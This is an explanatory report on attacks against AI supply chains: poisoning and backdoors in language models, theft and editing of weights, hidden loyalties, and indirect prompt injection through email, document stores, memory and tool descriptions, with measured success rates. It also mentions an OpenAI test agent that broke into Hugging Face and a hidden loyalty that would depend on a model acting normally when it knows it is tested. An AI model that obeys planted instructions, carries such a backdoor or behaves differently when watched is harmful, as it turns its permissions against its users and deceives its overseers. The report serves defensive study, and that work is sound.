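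Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. On harmful requests, the score rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher. The trend was weaker for political bias (0.040) and weakest for the code backdoor (0.024), which was the only one of the three tests with a trigger. The backdoor trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.129 after five passes over the data), so the evidence that larger models learn backdoors faster is weaker than the evidence that they learn bad behaviour faster.

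In Google's Gemma-2 family, by contrast, larger versions were less susceptible. All three trends are statistically significant when Gemma-2 is excluded, but this is weak evidence for them because Bowen and colleagues excluded it after seeing its results. The researchers suggest that Gemma-2 may differ because of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, or because its smallest version is unusually easy to poison.

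### A trigger with no suspicious words

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, so a filter that searches for odd words or phrases would miss the poisoned examples. A language model needs information about the position of each word to tell "the bank sued the vendor" from "the vendor sued the bank". That information also indicates how long the text is, so a model can learn to behave differently once the text passes a certain length.

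The researchers started with simple labelling tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The poisoned examples were coherent texts of the chosen length with the attacker's label in place of the right one. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average. To check what the model had learned, they gave it short texts but altered the position numbers so that the words appeared further apart. The model chose the attacker's label for 24% of the unaltered texts, about what one would expect with four topics. That rose to 82% when they doubled the spacing and 100% when they tripled it. Shifting every position by the same amount had no effect, so the model was responding to the distances between words.

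The same kind of trigger could also make a model leak secrets. One model revealed an application developer's hidden instructions, including instructions it had never seen in training. In another test, a long enough conversation set off the backdoor, and the model produced a command to email the chat history to an attacker. It did this correctly in 75% of 32 trials with conversations of at least 700 tokens, compared with 1% of 100 trials below 500. Wen and colleagues checked only the first 30 tokens of the email against the real history, and they call the result a proof of concept.

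The figure of 90 examples comes from the labelling tasks and may not apply to leaking instructions or sending email. The method also hides only the trigger, so a check of the answers could still catch the wrong label, leaked instruction or strange email command in each poisoned example. Real training data also contains many long requests with proper answers, which teach the model to answer such requests normally. When Wen and colleagues added 100 of these examples, success fell to 95% for a backdoor that fired above a certain length and to 78% for one that needed an exact length. They did not test the thousands that a large dataset might contain.

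### Does later clean training remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean data helps most when the new examples contradict the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues had used German questions with English answers on Pythia. The same method also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, where about 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate below 30%. Enough clean training can also work even if it does not target the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

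Other backdoors have lasted longer. Wen and colleagues used coding examples to plant the instruction-leaking backdoor, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories. The attack still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted news almost exactly as well as one that had never been poisoned.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies a finished model containing a backdoor to a developer, who then trains it as a software agent. When the agent read a certain comment in the code, the backdoor made it send a file of passwords to the attacker. This worked every time before the developer's training, which consisted of 3,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates on clean coding tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving problems. The table shows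 the backdoor's success rates afterwards, each from 100 test cases.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after SFT | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after SFT | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

To make the strengthened version, the attacker trained the model further before releasing it, guided by an approximation of what one step of clean training does to a backdoor:

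L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · h)

θ stands for the model's weights, η for the step size, and L for the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's command. The gradient of the clean training loss is g, and the gradient of the backdoor's loss is h. A clean training step strengthens the backdoor when g and h point in similar directions, making their dot product positive, and erodes it when they point in opposite directions. An attacker therefore wants a backdoor that starts with a low loss and whose gradient conflicts as little as possible with the gradient from training on ordinary coding work.

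The 30-billion-parameter result is less alarming than it looks, because a developer who ran a standard coding benchmark would surely notice the drop in performance. The original model solved 33.7% of the problems, and the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. The benchmark would not have exposed the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, because the original solved none of the problems. It is also unclear why reinforcement learning did not weaken the backdoor. The clean tasks never triggered it, so the agent was never penalised for it, but that was also true during SFT. Reinforcement learning may have changed the model less because it was much shorter and came after SFT had removed most of the backdoor.

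In an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to write safe code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. Souly and colleagues report that these backdoors also survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. According to Zhan and colleagues, the code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model helpful, honest and harmless. In *Sleeper Agents* too, SFT on well-behaved examples was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

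These results suggest that SFT erodes backdoors more than reinforcement learning does, and that it works best when the clean examples resemble the situations that trigger the backdoor. News sorting has little in common with the coding requests that Wen and colleagues poisoned, which may be why so much of that backdoor survived. A backdoor's survival also depends on how the attacker plants it. Someone who controls the whole model before release can prepare it to keep its backdoor through later training, which a contractor who slips in a few dozen examples cannot do. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoors during pretraining, as facts in ordinary prose, and these hardly weakened. The effect of model size is less clear, because larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* but the three sizes in the table show no steady trend.

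### Does the attacker need an insider?

Banerjee and Aarne rank post-training poisoning beside pretraining poisoning as one of the two main ways to attack a model's integrity. Most post-training data is private, but a contractor who writes or rates examples for a supplier could poison it without access to the developer's computers. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the public web.

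An attacker who publishes a dataset doesn't even need to be hired. Wen and colleagues used an open collection of coding examples, and Rando and Tramèr used Anthropic's open comparisons. A small vendor might well download data like this, and whoever published it would then influence how the vendor's assistant behaves.

The evidence that attackers could corrupt a model through user ratings is weaker. Rando and Tramèr remark that dishonest labels would be harder to weed out if a developer automatically trained on feedback from millions of untrusted users, but they did not test this. An attacker would need enough accounts to supply a meaningful share of the ratings, and the attack would depend on the developer using those ratings and reusing the same requests in training.

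Paying customers can also fine-tune some private models through a public service. In 2024, OpenAI's checks stopped Bowen and colleagues from training GPT-4o on disguised harmful examples alone, but accepted a dataset that mixed 2% of these examples with 98% harmless ones. The resulting model refused 4% of harmful requests, down from 94%. Fine-tuning changes only the customer's own copy, so it would affect the bank only if the bank bought a product built on that copy.

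Nobody knows how often these attacks happen outside the laboratory. A contractor's examples may have to pass a review hidden from the contractor, and a company might drop a bad batch without learning that it was deliberate. Rando and Tramèr mention a partial safeguard, which is to have one person write the request and another judge the answers. In the dataset they used, the same person did both.

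## Who can steal, alter or replace a model's files?

An attacker who can access a model's finished weights can copy the files, edit them, or replace them with a different model. Copying violates confidentiality, while editing and replacement violate integrity. Poisoning the training data also changes the weights, but only indirectly, and the poison may not survive filtering and later training.

### From the training cluster to the bank

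While a model trains, the cluster regularly saves snapshots of the weights to shared storage. The engineers who run the training and the storage administrators can access these snapshots. Other teams copy the weights to their own machines for post-training and testing, and an intruder needs access to only one copy to steal the model.

The route then depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. If it is closed, the developer loads the weights onto servers that answer customers' requests. A cloud company often owns these servers, and its administrators may also have access. The bank sends text and gets text back, but never holds the file. If the model is open-weight, the developer uploads the file to a public site such as Hugging Face, a major host of open models. Anyone can then download it, change it and upload the result under another name. The bank's vendor may start from the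 original or from a version that someone else has changed, and may compress or fine-tune it before delivery. After delivery, the bank's own administrators can also alter the copy.

In an essay that preceded *AI Integrity*, Banerjee describes a "model swap" on the closed route, in which an intruder in the deployment systems replaces the real weights with a poisoned version they trained themselves. Guarding the training data doesn't prevent this, because the poisoned version never went through the developer's training. The developer could catch the swap by regularly checking the running weights against a recorded hash.

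### Which thieves can a developer keep out?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on theft because the weights combine everything expensive about a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret and might be inferred from the weights. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

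Model weights can fill terabytes, which helps the defender because an unauthorised transfer takes time and someone may notice it. Most staff who use the weights don't need to read them freely, so a developer can put them behind an interface that lets staff run the model but not copy the weights. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer can't disconnect it from the internet.

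RAND's five security levels describe the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make an opportunistic attempt with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
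| SL5 | The most capable of these institutions, when the theft is a top priority for them |

RAND based the levels on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and estimated which attackers could carry out which attacks by roughly averaging their opinions. Most interviewees commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some disagreed strongly.

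Not all developers describe their security on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put in place more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It said one control limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the weights harder to steal because the files are so large. The stated aim is closest to SL3 and falls short of the state operations in SL4 and SL5, but this comparison is an inference because Anthropic uses its own scale.

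The bank would learn little about tampering even from a well-founded claim to SL4. RAND restricted its study to theft, and Banerjee argues that nobody has built an equivalent framework for integrity. A bank that runs a published model still has good reason to protect its copy from changes. RAND's remark that there is no value in securing particular copies of a published model is true for confidentiality but not for integrity.

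### A small edit in a large file

The large size of a model's weights protects them much better against copying than against editing. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*BadEngram*, 2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by changing 32.8 million of them, or 0.019%. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the changes total about 66 megabytes.

The altered numbers all belong to a memory component, which some recent models use to hold more knowledge without doing much more calculation. When the model reads a short run of tokens, the component looks up matching entries in a large table and feeds them into the model's calculation. A gate controls how strongly they count. In Engram, the DeepSeek design that gave the attack its name, the contribution is roughly

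v = α · W e, with α = σ(h · k / √d)

where e is the retrieved entry and W a learned matrix that converts it into a form the rest of the model can use. The model's current internal state is h, and k is a key computed from e. Both are normalised vectors of length d. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the gate opens wider when the entry fits the context. Since the same trigger always retrieves the same entries, an attacker can train this component to turn those entries into a push towards the attacker's answer.

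Fogel and colleagues first tested the idea on a small model of 14.2 million parameters that sorted artificial requests into five classes. The trigger made it choose the attacker's class 96.6% of the time. When they closed the gates or restored the clean values that the trigger retrieved, the success rate fell to 0.32% or less, even though the rest of the model still received the trigger. Feeding the doctored component's output into a clean model brought the rate back to 96.6%. This is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory, at least in the small model, but they did not repeat these interventions on Qwen.

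In Qwen, the backdoor was meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests. The researchers trained one doctored version for each of two standard sets of such requests:

| Model | Trigger present? | Harmful answers, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean | Yes | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Doctored | No | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Doctored | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

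Every request was wrapped in jailbreak text, which the clean model almost always resisted, so the figures measure the combined effect of the trigger and a jailbreak. The zeros don't rule out occasional misbehavior, because a model that misbehaved 5% of the time would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of showing none in 50 requests. The doctored model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the clean one 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

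Crude edits to weights, such as random noise, are easy to catch, although Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip the checks. BadEngram's edits came from training and left ordinary performance almost intact, but comparing the complete files with a trusted copy would reveal them. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher, and it accepted the clean copy of Qwen and rejected the doctored one. An incomplete check can miss the backdoor, for example if it covers the main body of the model or the memory table but not the small set of parameters that connects them. The checker also accepts a model that was doctored before the publisher signed it.

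### What a thief can prepare offline

To work out an edit like this, an attacker needs a full copy of the model. Anyone can download Qwen for free, but an attacker would have to steal a closed model before working out how to tamper with it. Thieves could then experiment on their own computers, where the developer would have no record of what they did. They could try hundreds of triggers, run the public safety tests on each version, and keep one that passes. They could also simulate the developer's later training, as Zhan and colleagues did to make a backdoor more resistant to clean fine-tuning.

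A thief who alters a stolen model would still need to regain access to install it, and permission to read the weights does not necessarily include permission to overwrite them. Even without that access, the thief can search the stolen copy for inputs that defeat its safety rules and try them on the real service, where they may work because the weights are the same.

### Insiders and secret loyalties

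Some insiders can already read and write the weights. RAND puts them at the same level as crime syndicates. An executive could be a harder case than either, because they might order a change through official channels. The engineers who made it would have permission, and the finished model would carry the company's genuine signature. The change would still violate integrity if the executive hid it from everyone else, because integrity rules out secret changes as well as unauthorised ones.

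The simplest goal for such a person is a password. Banerjee imagines a model that drops its safety rules for anyone who knows a certain phrase, and suggests that this person could use a sufficiently capable model to gain power or plant backdoors in later models. Experiments by Rando and Tramèr, by Souly and colleagues, and in BadEngram have demonstrated backdoors that unlock harmful answers in much this way. Using one to gain power or to plant backdoors in later models is conjecture about far more capable systems, and Banerjee labels it a quick take that he has not fully stress-tested.

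A secret loyalty would go further, since it would need no password. Banerjee's view of the danger assumes that training can reliably instil a particular disposition and that anyone else would find it difficult to prove the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain. If they hold, a loyal model that helped build its successor might also pass on the loyalty.

None of the experiments described so far comes close to this, because they all produced a fixed response to a fixed condition. A loyalty would probably also be hard to hide, for a reason Banerjee raises against his own scenario of the doctored coding agent. A backdoor that fires in every American codebase fires so often that someone would plausibly find it before release, whereas one that needs an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects less software. A loyalty would influence behaviour more widely than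 either, so the model would have to recognise when people were testing it and act normally, which takes the awareness that Banerjee and Aarne found lacking.

### A doctored model for under $100

Outsiders can alter a copy of an open-weight model without breaking in. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the software security company Semgrep, fine-tuned one to write vulnerable code. According to Digital Trends, which credits The Register, ten poisoned examples were enough, and the work cost less than $100 and took about an hour. The vulnerable code would let an attacker run commands on a machine that used it. In an earlier, milder test, she got a model to switch JavaScript conventions even when instructed not to.

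The report does not name the model, give a success rate, or explain what triggered the behaviour or how she tested it. It also says larger models were easier to compromise, but Bowen and colleagues found only weak evidence of that for a backdoor in code.

The cost of the attack matters more here than the number ten, which attracted attention. An attacker who has to slip examples into somebody else's dataset wants to use as few as possible, but one who trains and publishes their own version of a model can use ten thousand. The price and the hour it took suggest that almost anyone could carry out the second kind of attack, and an earlier demonstration had pointed the same way. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes using fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to make a model behave as if its instructions contained an extra, invisible line. A fraud filter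 built on that model would, for instance, approve any email from one chosen sender.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a more selective backdoor, planted in five open-weight models of different designs. It was added with a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that takes little compute to train. Whenever somebody asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models added a potentially malicious passage. They behaved normally on every other task tried. A bank that tested such a model on its own software would see nothing wrong unless its tests included kernel code.

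To spread a model like this, the attacker uploads it as a useful variant, perhaps one that is smaller or better at a certain language. People who download it tend to judge it by its description and benchmark scores, and a backdoor need not affect either. Others may build further variants from it, and the vendor at the end of the chain may not know who made the attacker's version.

Sites that host models are also targets. In July 2026, an automated agent broke into Hugging Face. Five days after the break-in was disclosed, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own, according to Simon Willison. The company had been running a hacking benchmark on an unreleased model, and the test went wrong. OpenAI was not trying to alter anyone's weights. But an intruder who could overwrite files on such a site could replace a model under its developer's real name, and even users who avoid unknown publishers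 would download it.

Some people modify open models without hiding it. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. People who do this to their own copy know its safeguards don't work, but it becomes infiltration if they pass the model on to someone who believes the safeguards are intact.

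### Dormant until the customer adapts it

The doctored models above can misbehave as soon as the customer downloads them. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built one that does nothing harmful until the customer has adapted it to a new task. They studied image classifiers, which are much smaller than foundation models for language, and a form of customisation called visual prompt learning, which takes little computation. The customer leaves the downloaded model unchanged and trains a border of coloured pixels to go around every image. With the right border, a model that recognises a thousand kinds of object can, for example, read house numbers.

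The attacker can't know which border the customer will end up with, so they rehearse. They train a border on similar images, then adjust the model's weights so that the backdoor works with that border, and repeat. Each adjustment tries to reduce

ℓ = γ ℓ_trigger + β ℓ_task + α ℓ_original

The three terms measure errors on images with the trigger (where the attacker's chosen answer counts as correct), on normal images from the customer's task, and on the model's original task. The weights γ, β and α set their relative importance. When the researchers kept only the first term, the attack always worked, but the model got just 3% of its original task right, so any customer would have rejected it.

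With all three terms, the trigger worked on the customised ResNet-50, a standard classifier, for 98.7% of photographs of everyday objects, 99.2% of house numbers and 96.9% of satellite images. Without customisation, the model put only 0.1% of images with the trigger in the attacker's class, the same as a clean model.

A careful customer might have noticed that the doctored ResNet-50 scored about 72% on its original task, compared with 76% for the clean one. But the attacker had already trained it on images like the everyday photographs, so after customisation it reached 91% on them, compared with 52% for the clean model, and would probably have looked like the better choice.

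Yang and colleagues tried six published defences, three that detect backdoors and three that remove them. Two of the detectors judged all six doctored models clean. The third flagged both versions of one design but mostly missed the other four models. They write that they ran the detectors on the customised models, when the trigger alone was enough to set off the backdoor. Scanning later would therefore not have solved the problem, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes such misses to scanning while the backdoor is dormant.

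The evidence against the removal methods is weaker than it first appears, partly because the researchers tested two of the three on only one model. One of these, CLP, removed the backdoor but cut accuracy on the customer's task from 77.5% to 52.1%, which the researchers count as a failure. A clean model of the same design reached only 54.1%, so CLP seems to have removed mostly the extra accuracy that came from the attacker. A customer who knew this might accept the result. The other method ruined the model and left the backdoor in place.

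The attacker also has to guess the customer's task fairly well. In one test, the attacker rehearsed on faces but the customer sorted everyday photographs. The trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the model classified only 11.5% of normal images correctly, little better than guessing among ten classes. The customer also has to match the old labels to the new ones in the way the provider recommends. Help Net Security notes that there is no record of the attack in deployed systems. These experiments also do not show that it would work on a language model like the bank's assistant.

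### Files that run code, and models that change when compressed

A downloaded model can also attack the bank through conventional malicious code. Some file formats can store code alongside the weights, and the loading software runs that code when it opens the file. The attacker could then control the computer before the model produces any output. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by JFrog, another security company, that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. That percentage does not measure how many people downloaded them.

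Formats that store only numbers remove this danger, but the numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor. A scanner for malicious code would have passed AISLE's models if they had come in such a format. In an intermediate case, Fogel and colleagues had earlier hidden instructions in a model's chat template, a small text file that comes with the model and arranges each conversation before the model reads it. A check of the weights would not cover this file.

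An attacker can also hide harmful behavior that appears only when a model is compressed. Vendors often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper machines. If they round to one decimal place, for instance, 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-size models end up as the same compressed one. An attacker can start with a compressed model that misbehaves and search among the full-size models that round to it for one that behaves well. Anyone who tests the full-size model finds nothing wrong, and the vendor then produces the harmful version by compressing it. The bank would have to test the compressed model, because that is the one it will use.

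### Open or closed?

*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026), published by Paxton-Fear's employer, Semgrep, argues that nobody has tools to detect tampering reliably, even in open weights. Semgrep sells software security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but its view fits the results for BadBone. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is more optimistic and presents research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, though it describes this as groundwork.

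*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, accepts the call for independent checks but objects to singling out open models. A hostile variant is a new file with a new hash, so customers who insist on the developer's original release are unaffected. Comparing weights and probing a model's internal activity require access to the model, which anyone can have if the weights are open. The provider of a closed model can replace it at any time without the customer knowing.

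The reply is right about variants, since the $100 attack changed only Paxton-Fear's own copy, but it is less convincing about the original release. A hash confirms that the bank has the file the developer published, but that file could already have been poisoned by a stranger's web pages or someone on the developer's staff. flyingpenguin suggests that outsiders could retrain the model from verified data and compare the results. That requires the training data as well as the weights, and developers of open-weight models often keep the data private. Even with the data, few outsiders could afford to retrain the largest models.

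Far fewer people can change a closed model, and no outsider can pass off a variant as the original to a customer who connects directly to the developer. The developer can also withdraw a bad version from everyone at once. But the bank has to trust the developer about which model it is using. It could send the same test questions every week and compare the answers, but a legitimate update would also change them, and a well-made backdoor might not.

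## How do attackers reach a deployed model through what it reads?

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data or weights can still write something the model will read while it works. The bank's coding assistant reads bug reports, web pages and third-party libraries, and any of these can carry an indirect prompt injection. The attack leaves the model's files untouched, so comparing them with the developer's originals would show no difference.

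*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between direct injection, where the attacker talks to the model, and indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Indirect injection has grown more dangerous since then because many chatbots have become agents.

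### One stream of text

Before a model responds, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents or tool results into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has learned how to respond to them from training examples. Recent models usually give the user's words more authority than a document's, but this tendency is learned, and nothing in the models' design enforces it.

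In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Gilles Walbrou of the security company DataDome compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the form's contents separately from the command, so the database never treats them as code. A language model has no such separate input, because it uses the same weights to understand a document and to follow an instruction.

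Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work either. If a programmer asks the bank's assistant to install a library according to its manual, the assistant has to follow steps that a stranger wrote. It has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write text that misleads it.

Test results fit this account. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. Dziemian and colleagues also found that some of the attacks that transferred best between models imitated the markers between parts of the input or contained fake user messages. They took attacks of these kinds that had already succeeded once and tried them on a range of models, and about 30% worked.

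### From an email to an unwanted action

Dziemian and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to check their inbox for anything urgent. The inbox contains a reminder about a contract deadline and an email from the attacker that looks like an advertisement. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that makes the surrounding software fetch the messages. The software then adds the text of the messages, including the attacker's, to the model's input.

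The advertisement contains a command for the assistant to mark the deadline reminder as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model treats this text as an instruction to follow, it next outputs a tool call that marks the reminder as read. The software runs the call because it is in the right format and the assistant has permission to change messages. The user then receives a plausible summary of the other emails and misses the deadline.

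Conventional security software would not detect this attack, because the attacker stole no password and the assistant used only the permissions it had. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*, meaning that it uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. The user is unlikely to notice the attack either. Many assistants log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

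### Web pages and email

Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, so outsiders can write to this channel more easily than to any other. The effect of an attack usually lasts for one task, but a page can affect every assistant that visits it until someone takes it down.

The best-known product flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft's Copilot assistant and became public in 2025. François Deruty of the security company Sekoia told Clubic that EchoLeak had proved attackers could hide an instruction in an email, for instance as white text on a white background near the signature. He said defences had since adapted but the principle remained valid.

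Attackers can also plant instructions in places that few people think of as documents, such as security logs. Adrien Merveille of Check Point, another security company, told Clubic about a firm that used agents to search its logs for signs of an attack. The logs recorded the free-text fields that every web request includes. Attackers used one of these fields to tell the agent to stop logging their activity for ten minutes, and later told it to resume. The story is an anecdote, since Merveille did not name the firm and his company sells protection, but the route is plausible because an agent that searches logs for attacks has to read text that attackers wrote.

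An injection's success rate depends on how the agent handles each source. *LivePI* (2026) tested agents under fairly realistic conditions. Injections by email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, while injections in a group chat succeeded against every model tested. *LivePI* attributes the group chat result at least partly to how the agent handled chat content. An agent that accepts requests through a group chat may not distinguish well between its owner and the other members.

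### Document stores

Many companies connect a model to their own documents, such as manuals, contracts and customer messages. Software splits these into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the model's input.

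Anyone who can add a document can therefore reach the model. This may include every employee, a supplier who sends in a manual, or a customer who files a support ticket. The attacker's passage must resemble the questions people ask closely enough for the software to select it, and it must then have the intended effect on the model. It can affect everyone who asks about that subject until someone removes it. Removing the original file may not be enough if the store keeps its own copy.

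A poisoned passage can work without containing an instruction. If it gives the wrong account number for a supplier, the model may repeat the error, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent this. A passage could also contain the trigger for a backdoor planted during pretraining.

Natanzi and Tang recommend labelling each passage with its source, accepting documents only from approved sources and checking whether the documents are out of date. These measures suit a store of official manuals better than a store of customer messages, which come from outsiders.

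### Lasting memory

Some assistants save notes about a user or project, which the software adds to the model's input in later conversations. Outsiders usually can't edit these notes directly, but they may be able to make the assistant save one by putting an injection in a web page or email it reads.

The attacker needs to succeed only once, because the planted note stays until someone deletes it. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the assistant may act on the note weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. The note may be hard to find because the email that caused it is long forgotten. If the software does not record where each note came from, a planted one looks the same as one based on the user's own words. Natanzi and Tang add that contamination can spread from one user to another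 when their memories are poorly separated.

Kasabji says security researchers, not criminals, have carried out most of these attacks so far. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

### Tool descriptions

An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's publisher writes in ordinary language. The application typically adds the descriptions of all connected tools to the model's input, so a malicious description can affect the agent even if the agent never uses that tool. The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account or server, can write such a description. The effect lasts as long as the tool stays connected, and it can begin long after a customer approved the tool if the publisher changes the description.

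Ox Security, a vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. These included MCP servers, which are programs that give agents tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code when someone installed or loaded them. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would have missed many of these components.

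The percentages are shares of flagged components, so they don't show how common malicious tools are overall. Ox found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't verify the code. A customer could save the description and check for later changes, but 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, so there was no clean version to compare.

### How often do the attacks work?

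The largest set of results comes from a contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, which the AI security testing company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers would often lack. On the other hand, the rates include beginners' failed experiments. The best attacks were much more effective, and those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

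More capable models were not reliably safer. The contest showed only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack, and that link could easily be due to chance. On the benchmark in *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of attacked runs, but the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

All these rates count single attempts, and an attacker can try again. An attack that works once in 100 tries fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99^100, if the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success is therefore

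1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. At 0.2%, that takes about 346 tries, which is still manageable for someone who sends emails automatically.

Developers now publish results for repeated attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table compares some of Anthropic's results with those expected if each attempt were independent. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows are not evidence of steady progress from one model to the next.

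| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

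The measured rates are lower, probably because in some situations the attack never works, however often the attacker tries. Suppose the attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 7.5% of tries in 63% of the situations, and never in the rest. The expected success rates would then be 4.7% for one try, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which almost exactly match Gray Swan's measurements. This explanation is only a guess fitted to three numbers.

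An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. If 10,000 assistants read the same email and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, an average of 20 will do so, whether or not the attempts are independent. An attacker who subscribes to the same product can also test the attack on their own account first, so the victim's assistant may receive only the version that worked.

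The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports OpenAI's newest result. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests, attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because Anthropic's version of the test evidently differed from OpenAI's. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Measured against Sol's score in the same test, the success rate was about a tenth as high for Opus 5 and about a third as high for Astra.

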